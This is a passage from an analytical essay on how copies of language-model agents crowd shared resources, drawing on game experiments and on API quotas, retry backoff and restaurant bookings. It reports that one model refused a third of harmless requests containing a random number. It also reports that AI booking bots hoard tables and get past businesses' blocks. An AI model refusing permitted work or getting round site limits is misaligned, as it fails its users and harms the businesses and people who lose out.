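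The agents also need separate random numbers. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (Zhang, 2026) points out that shared randomness doesn't by itself make identical agents different, because they all see the same value. If a coordinating program puts the same random number in every agent's prompt, and all the copies use the same rule to turn it into a slot, they will all choose the same random slot. The urn in the earlier example works because each agent draws a different ball.

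Some models can decide sensibly when to randomize. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), agents on a grid of 81 positions saw only their own state and their neighbours' states, and could choose to roll a die. Over repeated updates, the conflicts between neighbours fell to zero and the agents stopped rolling. Unlike KPR agents in a single round, however, these agents could see whether a conflict remained.

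If copies choose just once, even a perfect random-number tool only brings them up to the mixed equilibrium, where ten agents would still leave 35% of the slots empty on average.

### Mixing different models

Algorithmic monoculture is the widespread use of the same or similar algorithms, which can make many decisions fail together. Ballestero and colleagues distinguish the similarity models show without an incentive from the similarity that remains or grows when they respond to one. Pairs of models that agreed more often without an incentive also tended to agree more often when they had to differ.

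The low agreement across all pairs of models suggests that an operator can reduce collisions by running different models. But the benefit is limited if each model always gives the same answer. Ten agents running two such models can fill at most two slots, and filling all ten would take ten models that each choose a different slot. Mixing models works better if each one also randomizes reasonably well, because the models then only need to have different biases.

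It may also become less useful as models improve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models trade in 64 simulated market situations. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then measured how strongly the rest was correlated between models. The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. A pair's average score on general capability tests accounted for roughly half of the variation in correlation, and sharing a developer made no significant difference.

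The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than they appear, because they come from only seven models and so are not independent observations. At most four of the pairs can have shared a developer, so the study could easily have missed an effect of using models from the same company. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers per model in each situation, which removes some of the randomness that would make individual agents differ.

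The traders also had no incentive to avoid one another. When Ballestero and colleagues gave models such an incentive, reasoning models agreed less often than the others. Greater capability may therefore make models more alike by default but better at differing when a task requires it. Neither study tests which effect would be stronger in a mixed fleet competing for slots.

Similar behaviour helped the market when the models had accurate information. In further simulations, Ross and colleagues used copies of one model to replace traders who bought and sold at random, and prices moved closer to the asset's true value. The effect reversed when every copy read the same commentary falsely describing the displayed value as 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

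In KPR, agreeing on a slot isn't useful even when the agents' information is accurate, because each slot serves only one agent. In a market, by contrast, all traders can be right to buy the same underpriced asset, at least until its price has risen.

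## What language-model agents do in repeated crowding games

Unlike copies of a language model that choose only once, copies that play repeatedly each have a record of their past choices and the results. These records can differ, and the copies could use the differences to spread out. But if the records are much the same and the copies reason about them in the same way, they may move together from one crowded option to the next.

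No published study appears to have put LLM agents into the KPR game, although some models have played a related game called MAD Chairs. Most of the evidence comes from El Farol, minority and other two-option games. These games can show whether agents respond alike to the same information, which would also matter in KPR, but the losses in them can't be used to estimate the size of losses in KPR.

Two-option games are also harder in one respect, because everyone on a crowded road has the same reason to leave. Win-stay, lose-shift can therefore send the whole crowd to the other road. In KPR, the same rule fills every slot, because a crowded slot still serves one visitor, who can return to it, and the rest have many other slots to try.

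### Fifty drivers and two roads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports experiments in which 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds per run. A trip took $20+80x$ minutes, where $x$ was the share of agents on that road, so the average was 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all took the same road. Each agent saw its own road and travel time for the last five rounds. In three of the four conditions, all agents also received the same daily message.

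| Daily message | Average travel time, minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 |
| *For comparison: independent coin tosses* | 60.8 |

Agents given only their own history did worst. In one run, the 50 agents split 21 to 29 between two roads in the first round and 29 to 21 in the second. All 29 agents on the slower road then switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so 48 agents were on the same road. From then on, almost the whole group changed roads every round.

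The tip seems to have worked well only because about half of the agents followed it. When the tip also included yesterday's travel times, more agents followed it and the average trip rose to 80 minutes. With the warning, about 96% of agents stayed on the same crowded road because they expected the others to leave it. At a split of 47 to 3, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone, but hardly any did, even when the runs continued to round 100. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this reasoning.

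People did much better than agents. Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, the same as a group of that size would average by tossing coins, whether they saw the travel times or the tip with the warning. Groups of 20 agents averaged 73 and 96 minutes in those two conditions. Some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it, while the agents all took it at nearly the same rate. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and they averaged 44 minutes while the agents averaged 80.

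Seeing more of what others have done can make crowding worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B play El Farol for 20 rounds. Every agent received a summary of the previous round, and the researchers varied how many of the others' individual choices each could see. Payoffs generally fell as agents saw more, although not steadily. Agents tended to do the opposite of what they saw others do, so those that saw the same crowd often avoided it together. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) reports that ten GPT-3.5 agents also chose mainly by reacting to the last round. Their results fluctuated more in El Farol than in games where past rounds are a better guide.

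### Two servers and a lottery

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), from the same research group, reports the experiment closest to KPR. Sixteen agents each have one job to finish within four rounds. Server A can process six jobs per round and server B two. If a server receives more requests than it can process, a lottery decides whose jobs it processes, and the other agents can try again in the next round.

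In one version, both servers worked throughout, and agents running GPT-6 Luna saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A, the ten that lost the lottery moved to B, and the eight whose jobs were still unfinished then went back to A. After three rounds, each group had finished 14 jobs, although the servers could have processed all 16 in two. When the agents did not see the request counts, those that lost mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

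A lottery gives winners and losers different histories but doesn't distinguish the losers from one another. The same could happen in KPR. Suppose ten copies all choose the same slot in the first round, and after each round the winners stay while the losers all move to the same empty slot. The group would need ten rounds to fill all ten slots. Agents that chose at random among the empty slots would usually need only a few.

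### Overload in small groups

If similar reasoning makes agents move together, better reasoning may not help. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, report that larger models cause more overload, meaning that requests exceed capacity in more rounds. Their 43 runs had three or four agents and lasted 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, an agent either requested one unit of a resource or waited. If requests stayed within capacity, agents that requested scored +1 and those that waited scored −1. If requests exceeded capacity, the scores were reversed. The agents knew the capacity and how many agents there were, and saw how many had made requests in the last five to ten rounds.

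With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. A random baseline, in which each agent requests the resource with probability 1/2 so that average demand equals capacity, overloads it in 31.25% of rounds.

But self-interested agents would not stick to this baseline. If the other three agents toss coins, a request pays off when at most one of them also requests, which happens half the time. Waiting pays off only when all three request, which happens one time in eight. An agent would therefore do better by always requesting. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent requests with a probability $p$ that makes the two options equally good:

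$$(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2=p^3.$$

The solution is $p\approx0.653$. Overload occurs when three or four agents request, which has probability

$$4p^3(1-p)+p^4\approx0.568.$$

The last column of the table shows how often four independent agents would have to request to cause each level of overload.

| | Overload | Matching request rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 31% | 50% |
| Smaller models | 54% | 64% |
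| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 57% | 65% |
| Larger models | 72.5% | 74% |

The smaller models were thus close to the equilibrium, and the larger ones were above it. Even constant overload can be an equilibrium under these payoffs. If three agents always request and one always waits, a requesting agent that switched to waiting would bring demand down to capacity and still lose.

Mori and Johnson chose the baseline as a safety standard and acknowledge that it need not maximize payoffs. Such a standard makes sense if overload could bring down a power grid. But the prompts told the agents to maximize their own payoff, so part of the gap between the models and the baseline comes from that goal. The group would still have done better by tossing coins, since an average of 1.25 agents win per round under the baseline, compared with 1.11 in equilibrium and a maximum of two.

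Overload also doesn't show that the agents' choices were correlated, since agents that request independently but too often can cause it. Mori and Johnson attribute it partly to similar reasoning, but their measurements suggest that excessive requesting mattered more. In runs with three agents and one unit, they gave all the agents the same personality. Agents described as cautious caused overload in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%, compared with 50% at equilibrium. The reported diversity scores imply that the correlations between agents' choices were typically below 0.15, although the measure counts an agent that never varied its choice as uncorrelated. Three independent agents would cause overload in 89% of rounds if each requested about 80% of the time.

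A sentence or two about personality changed overload by 64 percentage points, over three times the gap between larger and smaller models. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the large-model and small-model runs may also have differed in their mix of personalities or their method of adding randomness, and that either difference could explain the gap. They give no confidence intervals.

Two of their figures also conflict if both describe the same runs. They sorted the agents into three behavioural types and put 19 of the 20 agents from large-model runs with four agents into one type, whose members requested during overload in 21% of rounds on average. But an overload takes at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the agents in those runs must have done so in at least 54% of rounds on average.

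The models are also old. The smaller ones were GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the larger ones were GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, uses the same payoffs with seven agents and finds that diverse, learning agents cause more overload than simple ones when capacity is below about half the number of agents, and less when it is above. This is weak evidence about LLM agents. The models were tiny by current standards and only forecast demand, while separate code, which was given the capacity, turned the forecasts into choices. The simplest agents requested at random, at a rate equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. With a capacity of two, this causes overload in 32% of rounds, compared with 45% in the symmetric equilibrium, so agents that learned to pursue their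 own payoff could be expected to cause overload more often.

### A stronger model among weaker ones

A stronger model may help its user as long as few others have it. Chong, Khor and Ismady tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) with a minority game of 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Agents on the less popular side scored +1 and the others −1. Each agent saw the winning sides of the last three rounds, its own choices and payoffs in those rounds, and its total score.

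Their model assumes that the weaker agents lean towards one side and choose it with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. A stronger agent detects the lean and chooses the other side with probability $q$. If the stronger agents make up a share $f$ of the group, the expected lead of the side that the weaker agents favour, per agent, is

$$2\varepsilon(1-f)-(2q-1)f.$$

As long as this is positive, the stronger agents tend to be in the minority and win. It reaches zero when their share is

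$$f^*=\frac{2\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon+2q-1}.$$

Chong and colleagues estimated $\varepsilon$ at 0.039 from a group of weaker agents and $q$ at 0.737 from groups with one stronger agent. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of 0.14, which is between one and two agents out of 11.

Above the threshold, the outcome depends on whether the stronger agents take one another into account. If they all keep following the same rule, they become the majority and lose, which Chong and colleagues call herding. If they split up so that just enough of them take the minority side, they keep an advantage of about $2\varepsilon/f$ over the weaker agents in a large group. Chong and colleagues call this sharing. The table gives average payoffs per round and the advantage predicted for 11 agents in each case.

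| Stronger agents | Their payoff | Weaker agents' payoff | Advantage | Predicted if herding | Predicted if sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 | – | – | – |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – | – | – | – |

With six stronger agents out of 11, a share of 0.55, the advantage had turned into a clear disadvantage. Herding would produce this, but so would a common rule that had nothing to do with the weaker agents, because six agents are a majority whichever side they choose. Chong and colleagues calculate a disadvantage of 0.28 for such a rule, almost the same as for herding. The reversal therefore shows that the stronger agents had a habit in common, but not that they were outguessing the weaker ones. The advantage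 of a single stronger agent would be better evidence of outguessing, but its standard error is 0.13, which is larger than the advantage.

The payoffs of the uniform groups show how well each model coordinates with its own copies. If 11 agents toss coins, the average payoff is

$$-\binom{10}{5}\Big/2^{10}\approx-0.246.$$

The best possible average is −1/11 (about −0.09), because at most five agents can win. The weaker agents averaged −0.26, about the same as agents choosing by coin toss. The stronger agents did much worse, averaging −0.40, with only 3.3 winners per round compared with 4.1 for coin tosses. Neither group came close to the best outcome, so the shared history did not help them spread out.

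Chance in the coin tosses would typically move the average over 100 rounds by only about 0.02, so it can't explain the −0.40. But the −0.40 comes from two runs, with 50 analysed rounds each. Every condition was tested in one to three runs, with a single pair of models and a single prompt.

### Private random numbers

Chong and colleagues then gave every agent its own random number between 0 and 1 in each round, to use however it liked. The correlation between the stronger agents' choices fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. The random numbers did not restore the stronger agents' advantage. A single stronger agent lost its small edge. In the only run with both six stronger agents and random numbers, the stronger agents still did worse than the others, though the gap narrowed from 0.33 to 0.24.

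Most agents made little use of the number. The simplest way to turn it into a coin toss is to choose side A when it is below one half. The stronger agents' choices matched this rule 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The weaker agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations, but their choices matched the rule only 52% of the time. The all-weaker group nevertheless improved from −0.26 to −0.21, slightly better than coin tosses would give.

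Occasional coin tosses would not have been enough anyway. Under Chong and colleagues' formulas for large groups, stronger agents with a share of 0.55 would have to replace at least 86% of their choices with coin tosses to stay in the minority. They would then win barely more often than they lost, and a higher share would require even more coin tosses.

In the server experiment, private numbers greatly helped some models. Nine agents had one round left, and the servers could together process eight jobs. A status report still listed server A as unavailable, but a newer record showed that it had just processed a request. Almost all agents running Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Opus 5.5 acted on the record and chose A, so A completed six jobs and B was idle. If each agent had independently chosen A with the best shared probability, 74%, the average number of jobs completed would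 have been 7.4.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to the prompt without saying how to use it. They gave the nine agents in a group either the same number or different ones. The table shows average jobs completed across 24 groups per condition.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
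| GPT-6 Luna | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Sol and Gemini each chose A about as often overall when agents in a group received the same number as when they received different ones, so the improvement came from giving them different numbers. A shared number made Sol perform worse, because whole groups sometimes moved to B together. In a separate test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Opus refused a third of all requests that contained a number, which could be a problem in practice.

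Sol and Gemini used the number sensibly without being told to, while Luna and Haiku made almost no use of it. An operator would have to test each model before relying on it to use the number this way.

### Agents that can talk

None of these agents could communicate. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let 20 GPT-4o agents send messages to others nearby as they moved around a grid with a bar in the middle. Each agent kept a short written memory and moved at most one square per step, for 1,000 steps. The bar counted as crowded once 12 agents were inside, and only those inside learned whether it was crowded. The prompt set no task and offered no reward.

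In all ten runs, attendance rose to slightly above 12 and then stayed near that level, without the large swings of the road experiments. Agents inside chose to stay in 77% of steps when the bar was comfortable and 42% when it was crowded. In one run, an agent left a crowded bar and announced that it was making room for others. In an additional run with different starting positions, whole groups discussed leaving and then left together.

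Communication may have helped, but Takata and colleagues did not test agents that could not talk. The setting also prevented sudden swings in attendance, because agents inside noticed crowding at once and could only walk out one square at a time. It is unclear whether the slight overcrowding was a failure, since the agents had no payoff to lose and often wrote that they enjoyed the company. When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library", agents no longer gathered in groups before going in.

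### Whether more capable models crowd more

Letting a model reason before it answers reduced crowding for GPT-5.4 mini but worsened it for GPT-6 Luna. In the road experiments with the warning, reasoning cut GPT-5.4 mini's average travel time from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75, still worse than choosing roads by coin toss. Luna's groups did not get stuck on one road without reasoning, but at the model's default reasoning setting they got stuck in all ten runs, even when the message contained only the tip, and averaged about 90 minutes. Luna's explanations at that setting mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in 88% of the decisions that Ezaki and colleagues examined.

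When choosing between servers, Sol and Opus reasoned at length but still crowded onto A, as did Haiku, which reasoned little, and Luna, which didn't reason at all. Yet Sol was one of the two models that made good use of private numbers. Greater capability may therefore help agents use an existing difference between them without helping them create one.

A stronger model does not reliably reduce crowding, and in one pair of Gemini models the stronger one coordinated worse with its copies. These results don't show that capability causes crowding. The gap that Mori and Johnson found could come from the personalities in the prompts, and the six stronger agents' losses in the minority game could come from all six running the same model. Chong and colleagues suggest replacing those six with copies of a mid-range model. If the copies lost just as much, the problem would be the shared model rather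 than its strength.

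## How compute, API quotas and market slots differ from the restaurants

The 37% loss in the KPR game arises because each slot serves only one agent, and an agent that loses out cannot try again in that round. These conditions fit a labourer's lunch break better than most computer systems. Some of the resources that AI agents share consist of one large pool instead of many slots, most handle requests in order of arrival, and nearly all allow another attempt. Agents can still interfere with each other, but this more often causes delay or abandoned work than an empty slot.

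Kastampolidou, Papalitsas and Andronikos (2021) point out in *DKPRG or how to succeed in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant game* that the standard rule assumes all agents start from the same place, every restaurant is within reach, and no two restaurants are close enough for anyone to try both in one lunch break. Real restaurants tend to be closer together, so the paper's version of the game lets agents who lose out walk on to others nearby. By the paper's calculations, this raises utilization to between 85% and 95% on the first day.

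Reaching the top of that range takes many attempts. If losers try restaurants at random, utilization rises as slowly as in the blind search described earlier, reaching 95% after 18 attempts. A labourer has no time for that many, but a program might make them in a few seconds. How well the KPR game describes a resource therefore depends largely on how many attempts agents can make before the deadline.

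The table compares the standard game with three resources as they usually work.

| | KPR restaurant | Machines with a scheduler | API quota | Bookings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is capacity exclusive? | Yes | Usually | No, one shared pool | Yes |
| Do agents arrive at once? | Yes | It doesn't matter, since jobs wait | Often in bursts | No, the first request wins |
| Can losers retry? | No | They keep their place in the queue | Yes, after a wait | Yes, elsewhere or later |
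| What do losers observe? | That they got nothing | That their job is waiting | An error, often with a waiting time | "No availability" |
| What does failure cost? | One meal | Delay | Delay, or a lost session | A worse slot or none |

### Machines with and without a scheduler

Suppose 1,000 agents each send a one-hour job to one of 1,000 machines at random. If each machine queues its jobs, every job gets done, but some have to wait. About 63% of the machines are busy in the first hour, 26% in the second and 8% in the third. Jobs wait half an hour on average, and the last one usually finishes after five or six hours.

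If jobs have a deadline, this delay again causes some of them to be lost. When results are worthless after one hour, the agents complete 63% of the jobs, the same share as in the KPR game. With a deadline of two hours they complete 90%, and with three hours 98%.

A scheduler also avoids the delay. This program collects all jobs in one queue and assigns each to a free machine, so 1,000 jobs would start on 1,000 free machines at once. Agents no longer have to choose a machine, so the KPR problem does not arise. It can return when several fleets use the same machines through schedulers that lack access to one another's assignments. The problem also changes if a machine accepts several jobs and runs them all more slowly, because crowding then hurts every agent using that machine, as in El Farol.

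A simple queue can be enough when agents can wait. In *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026), ten agents each sent three requests to a language model running on a local server. In the reported runs, all ten finished without coordination on both kinds of server tested, because the servers queue requests internally. When one server was limited to two requests at a time, the total time was 28.5 seconds instead of 30.5, a difference small enough to be chance in a single comparison.

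### What pooling does

Agents often choose between pools of capacity, such as clusters with 100 machines each, and leave the choice of machine to a scheduler. Suppose total demand equals total capacity, and a large population chooses at random among pools that can each serve $c$ agents. The number of arrivals at a pool follows a Poisson distribution with mean $c$. If $P(k)$ is the probability of $k$ arrivals, the average number of unused places in a pool is

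$$\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}(c-k)P(k)=c\,P(c).$$

The sum is this simple because $kP(k)=cP(k-1)$, so nearly all its terms cancel. Dividing by $c$ gives the idle share, and utilization is

$$1-P(c)=1-\frac{e^{-c}c^c}{c!}.$$

| Capacity of each pool | Utilization |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Random fluctuations in arrivals grow only with the square root of the pool's size, so the share of slots left idle is roughly $0.4/\sqrt{c}$ in a pool of $c$ slots. A little spare capacity also reduces rejections proportionally more in a large pool. If demand is 10% below capacity, fewer than 1% of agents fail to get a slot in pools of 100, compared with 34% in pools of one.

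But pooling only evens out the random variation in independent choices, so agents that strongly favour the same pool can still waste most of the capacity. If 1,000 copies of a model choose among ten pools of 100 slots each and all pick the same one, they use 10% of the slots, whereas random choice would use 96%.

### API quotas

Programs send requests to a provider's model through an interface called an API, and the provider limits how much each customer can send. OpenAI limits requests and tokens (the word fragments that models process) per minute for each organization and project, not for each user. Anthropic's *Rate limits* also describes limits for whole organizations. A customer's agents therefore share one quota, and have to decide when to send a request rather than which slot to choose.

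Sharing an API quota is closer to El Farol than to KPR, because some agents must hold back whenever demand exceeds the limit. Exceeding the limit does less harm than in El Farol, though, because an API normally rejects only the excess requests.

Companies can also divide their quota, but they lose some of the benefit of pooling. If demand fluctuates at random around the limit, a quota of 100 requests per minute is 96% used as one pool, but 87% used if ten teams get ten requests each and can't use one another's share. Anthropic lets customers cap a team's use without reserving capacity for it. In its example, an organization has 40,000 input tokens per minute and caps one workspace at 30,000. Other workspaces can use whatever the capped workspace leaves, but the capped workspace can't exceed 30,000 even when the others are idle.

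If a provider enforces its limit over short periods, choosing when to send a request can become much like choosing a slot. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, in which case a short burst would fail. It uses a token bucket, which holds permits called "tokens" and refills steadily up to a maximum. Each accepted request uses one permit, and a request fails if no permits are left.

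Suppose agents send one request per second on average, at random times, and the bucket refills at the same rate. If it holds only one permit, each accepted request leaves it short for a second. The next request after that comes a second later on average, so one request gets through every two seconds and half the quota goes unused. A bucket that holds two permits brings utilization to 73%, and one that holds ten brings it to 95%. (These figures assume that agents don't retry and that failed requests use no permits.)

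Starting many agents at once can cause errors even if they stay within the quota. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from one million to ten million takes about an hour and a half.

An agent whose request fails learns more than an agent in the KPR game, because the error code can indicate why. At OpenAI and Anthropic, code 429 usually means that the agent's own organization has reached a limit, and at OpenAI it can also mean that traffic grew too fast. Code 503 at OpenAI and 529 at Anthropic can mean that the service is overloaded, and Anthropic's *HTTP errors* links 529 errors to high traffic across all users. An operator can prevent 429 errors by pacing its own agents, but it can't control other customers' traffic. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed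 amounts, so staying within a quota does not ensure service.

API responses can include the remaining quota and the time to wait before retrying. This helps a single agent, but copies of one model may all react to it the same way. If 50 agents each see that ten requests remain, they may all send one or all hold back, much as the simulated drivers all stayed on the crowded road after reading the same warning.

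### What a failed request can cost

A labourer who misses lunch loses one meal, whereas an agent that fails late in a task can lose all its work on that task. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that a coding agent uses 50,000 to 500,000 tokens per session, over dozens of requests that each depend on the previous response. If a session takes 30 requests and the agent stops at the first error, a failure rate of 1% per request ends 26% of sessions early.

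On April 15, 2026, Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at the same time with one API key. Three failed after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers attribute the failures to a lack of coordination and write that all 11 would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart. They did not report testing this, and agents that start at different times can still send later requests at the same time.

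It is also unclear whether the quota caused the errors. Two agents lost their connection and one received a gateway error (code 502) rather than the 429 that signals a rate limit. All their traffic went through a single network proxy, which may have been the bottleneck.

### Retries, backoff and random delay

Agents that fail at the same time and wait equally long will also retry at the same time. Suppose 100 agents send a request in the same second to a service that accepts ten per second. The table compares what happens under four rules, assuming rejected requests don't slow the service down.

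| What agents do after a failure | Seconds until all succeed | Requests sent |
|---|---|---|
| Retry every second | 10 | 550 |
| Wait 1 second, then 2, then 4 and so on | 512 | 550 |
| Retry at a random time within 1 second, then 2, then 4 and so on | Up to 16 | About 350 |
| Wait in one queue | 10 | 100 |

Retrying every second serves all the agents as fast as the service allows, but 450 of the requests are wasted. Doubling the wait after each failure, known as exponential backoff, gives an overloaded service time to recover, but by itself it leaves the agents synchronized. They all return at once, ten succeed, and the service sits idle for longer each time before the rest return.

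The third rule breaks up the burst by making each agent wait until a random moment within a window that doubles after every failure. The calculation assumes that each window ends before the next begins. The first windows are too short for all the agents to succeed, but by the fourth, about 20 agents are spread over eight seconds and practically all of them succeed. Agents don't need to know how many others are waiting, because the window keeps growing until there is room for them all.

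OpenAI recommends waiting at least as long as the error response specifies, then adding "a small random delay" so that clients don't all retry at once. But a small delay isn't always enough. In the example, the 90 agents that fail at first need at least nine seconds to all get through, so if they all retry within one second, 80 of them fail again.

The formula that Agyemang and colleagues use for retries has the same weakness. Before retry $k$, a request waits for

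$$d\cdot2^k+\text{a random time between }0\text{ and }d,$$

up to a maximum. The fixed part doubles each time but the random part does not, so requests that fail together return within $d$ seconds of each other. In their system this matters less, because all retries pass through a shared gate that limits how many go out at once. Agents that used the formula separately would not have that protection.

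In their main tests, which used a simulated API, 73% to 100% of agents failed without coordination in every scenario with ten or more agents. These rates are probably too high for ordinary software, because the simulated agents gave up at their first error. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, the company's official client library retries temporary failures twice by default, with exponential backoff. Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents retrying separately would overload the API again, but they did not test such agents. They compared shared retries with none, and in a run with 11 agents, seven died without retries and none died with the full system. (The full system lost 18% of agents in another test of the same scenario, so a difference of one or two agents means little.)

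Retries can also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If an application tries a request six times, and the library underneath makes three attempts each time, one failing request turns into 18. OpenAI therefore tells developers to switch off retries in one layer or count its attempts towards a common limit. Retrying is pointless for some errors. For example, when Anthropic's customers reach their monthly spending cap, their requests keep failing until the next month begins or they get a higher limit.

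### When a collision destroys every message

In all these cases the service rejects the excess and handles the rest. But in slotted ALOHA, a radio protocol from the 1970s, stations transmit in fixed time slots, and if two or more use the same slot, all their messages are lost. If attempts arrive independently at an average of $G$ per slot, the probability that exactly one station transmits is $Ge^{-G}$. This is highest at $G=1$, where about 37% ($1/e$) of slots carry a message. Polenakis and colleagues' harsher version of KPR gives the same figure for the same reason.

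| Attempts per slot | Slots used under the KPR rule | Slots used in slotted ALOHA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 30% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% |
| 2 | 86% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 15% |

Extra attempts always fill more slots under the KPR rule, even if most of them fail. In ALOHA, extra attempts reduce the number of successes once attempts average more than one per slot. Stations retry after a collision and cause more collisions, so throughput can fall towards zero. Backoff is therefore essential in a system like ALOHA, while in a KPR-like system it mainly reduces wasted requests.

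An API can behave more like ALOHA if failed requests use up quota. OpenAI counts them towards the per-minute limit and warns that continuously resending a request won't work. In an extreme case, an API might allow one request per second and count failures too. A request would then succeed only if nobody had sent one in the second before it. If requests arrive at random times, averaging one per second, 37% succeed, compared with 50% for the one-permit bucket that ignores failures.

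### Bookings and other market slots

Like a KPR slot, a restaurant table at eight o'clock, a medical appointment or a one-off item for sale online can go to only one user. But an online booking system handles requests one after another and shows at once that a slot is taken. Agents can then try another restaurant or time, if their users will accept one. If every user insists on the same restaurant, tables elsewhere stay empty however well the booking system works.

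Early refusal makes a big difference. In the simulations by Chakrabarti and colleagues in which agents move on from full queues, utilization fell from 100% to 68% when each queue had room for two agents instead of one. The 68% can be derived by letting $\tau$ be the average number of visits per restaurant, including visits by agents who find the queue full. If agents try restaurants at random, the average queue ends up with $2-(2+\tau)e^{-\tau}$ agents. There is one agent per restaurant, so this must equal 1, which gives

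$$e^{\tau}=2+\tau$$

and $\tau\approx1.146$. A share $e^{-\tau}$ of restaurants, about 32%, never gets a visitor. With room for three agents per queue, the same method gives a utilization of 64%.

A normal online booking works like a queue with room for one, and a waiting list works like a longer queue if the agents that join it stop looking elsewhere.

Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurant operators are struggling to manage automated booking requests, at a time when Meta has launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. InternetUA's *У Британії ШІ-боти телефонують у ресторани та бронюють столики* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, adds that the booking platform Resy has banned bots because they can refresh a page thousands of times and take every free table instantly. A co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine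 told the Guardian that he had argued with a realistic AI voice that phoned to book, and had asked it never to call again.

Other online markets face similar pressure. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) describes eBay and other businesses putting together policies to block AI agents, and some users finding ways around them.

These reports are evidence of crowding, but a restaurant may still be full if bots book every table. It loses capacity when the guests don't show up. Resy's *What Restaurant Operators Wish You Knew About Reservation Fraud* links bookings by bots and unauthorized resellers to no-shows and late cancellations. In the InternetUA article, a concierge who books tables for celebrities raises the same worry about app reservations, because the restaurant knows nothing about the customer.

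Agents could cause such losses without reselling anything, by booking more than their users need. Suppose there are as many agents as tables, and each successful agent books two tables and uses one. Half of the agents get nothing. If nobody releases the spare tables in time, half of the tables stay empty, compared with 37% under random choice.

The people who lose out may not be able to correct this. Rob Mosher, co-owner of a Chicago restaurant, says in the National Restaurant Association's *3rd party reservations unappetizing to customers* that guests see no availability online and assume they are shut out. They can't tell whether a diner or a reseller is holding a table. If they stop looking, a table that becomes free at the last minute may stay empty, even though plenty of people wanted it that morning.

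Serving requests in order of arrival also rewards speed, which has no value in the KPR game because the restaurant chooses among its visitors at random. If 1,000 agents check a booking page once per second for a day, they load it 86.4 million times without adding any tables. A standard economic model of such races is an all-pay auction. When the contestants are identical and know what the prize is worth, their total spending equals that amount on average. Agents may not go that far, but each agent that gets faster gives the others a reason to do the same. People who book by hand are at a disadvantage, and Barmann (2026) asks in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* whether they can still get the most sought-after tables.

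New York's Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, passed in 2024, bans third parties from selling reservations without the restaurant's consent, according to FOX Business' *Restaurateur says 'fighting for our lives' against reservation scalping trend*. The National Restaurant Association (2025) lists six other states where legislators have introduced similar bills. Such a ban removes one motive for hoarding tables, but it would not by itself stop personal assistants from racing to book for their own users. Jackson (2026), in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, questions whether the newer AI booking apps are legal in New York.

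## How little coordination removes the loss

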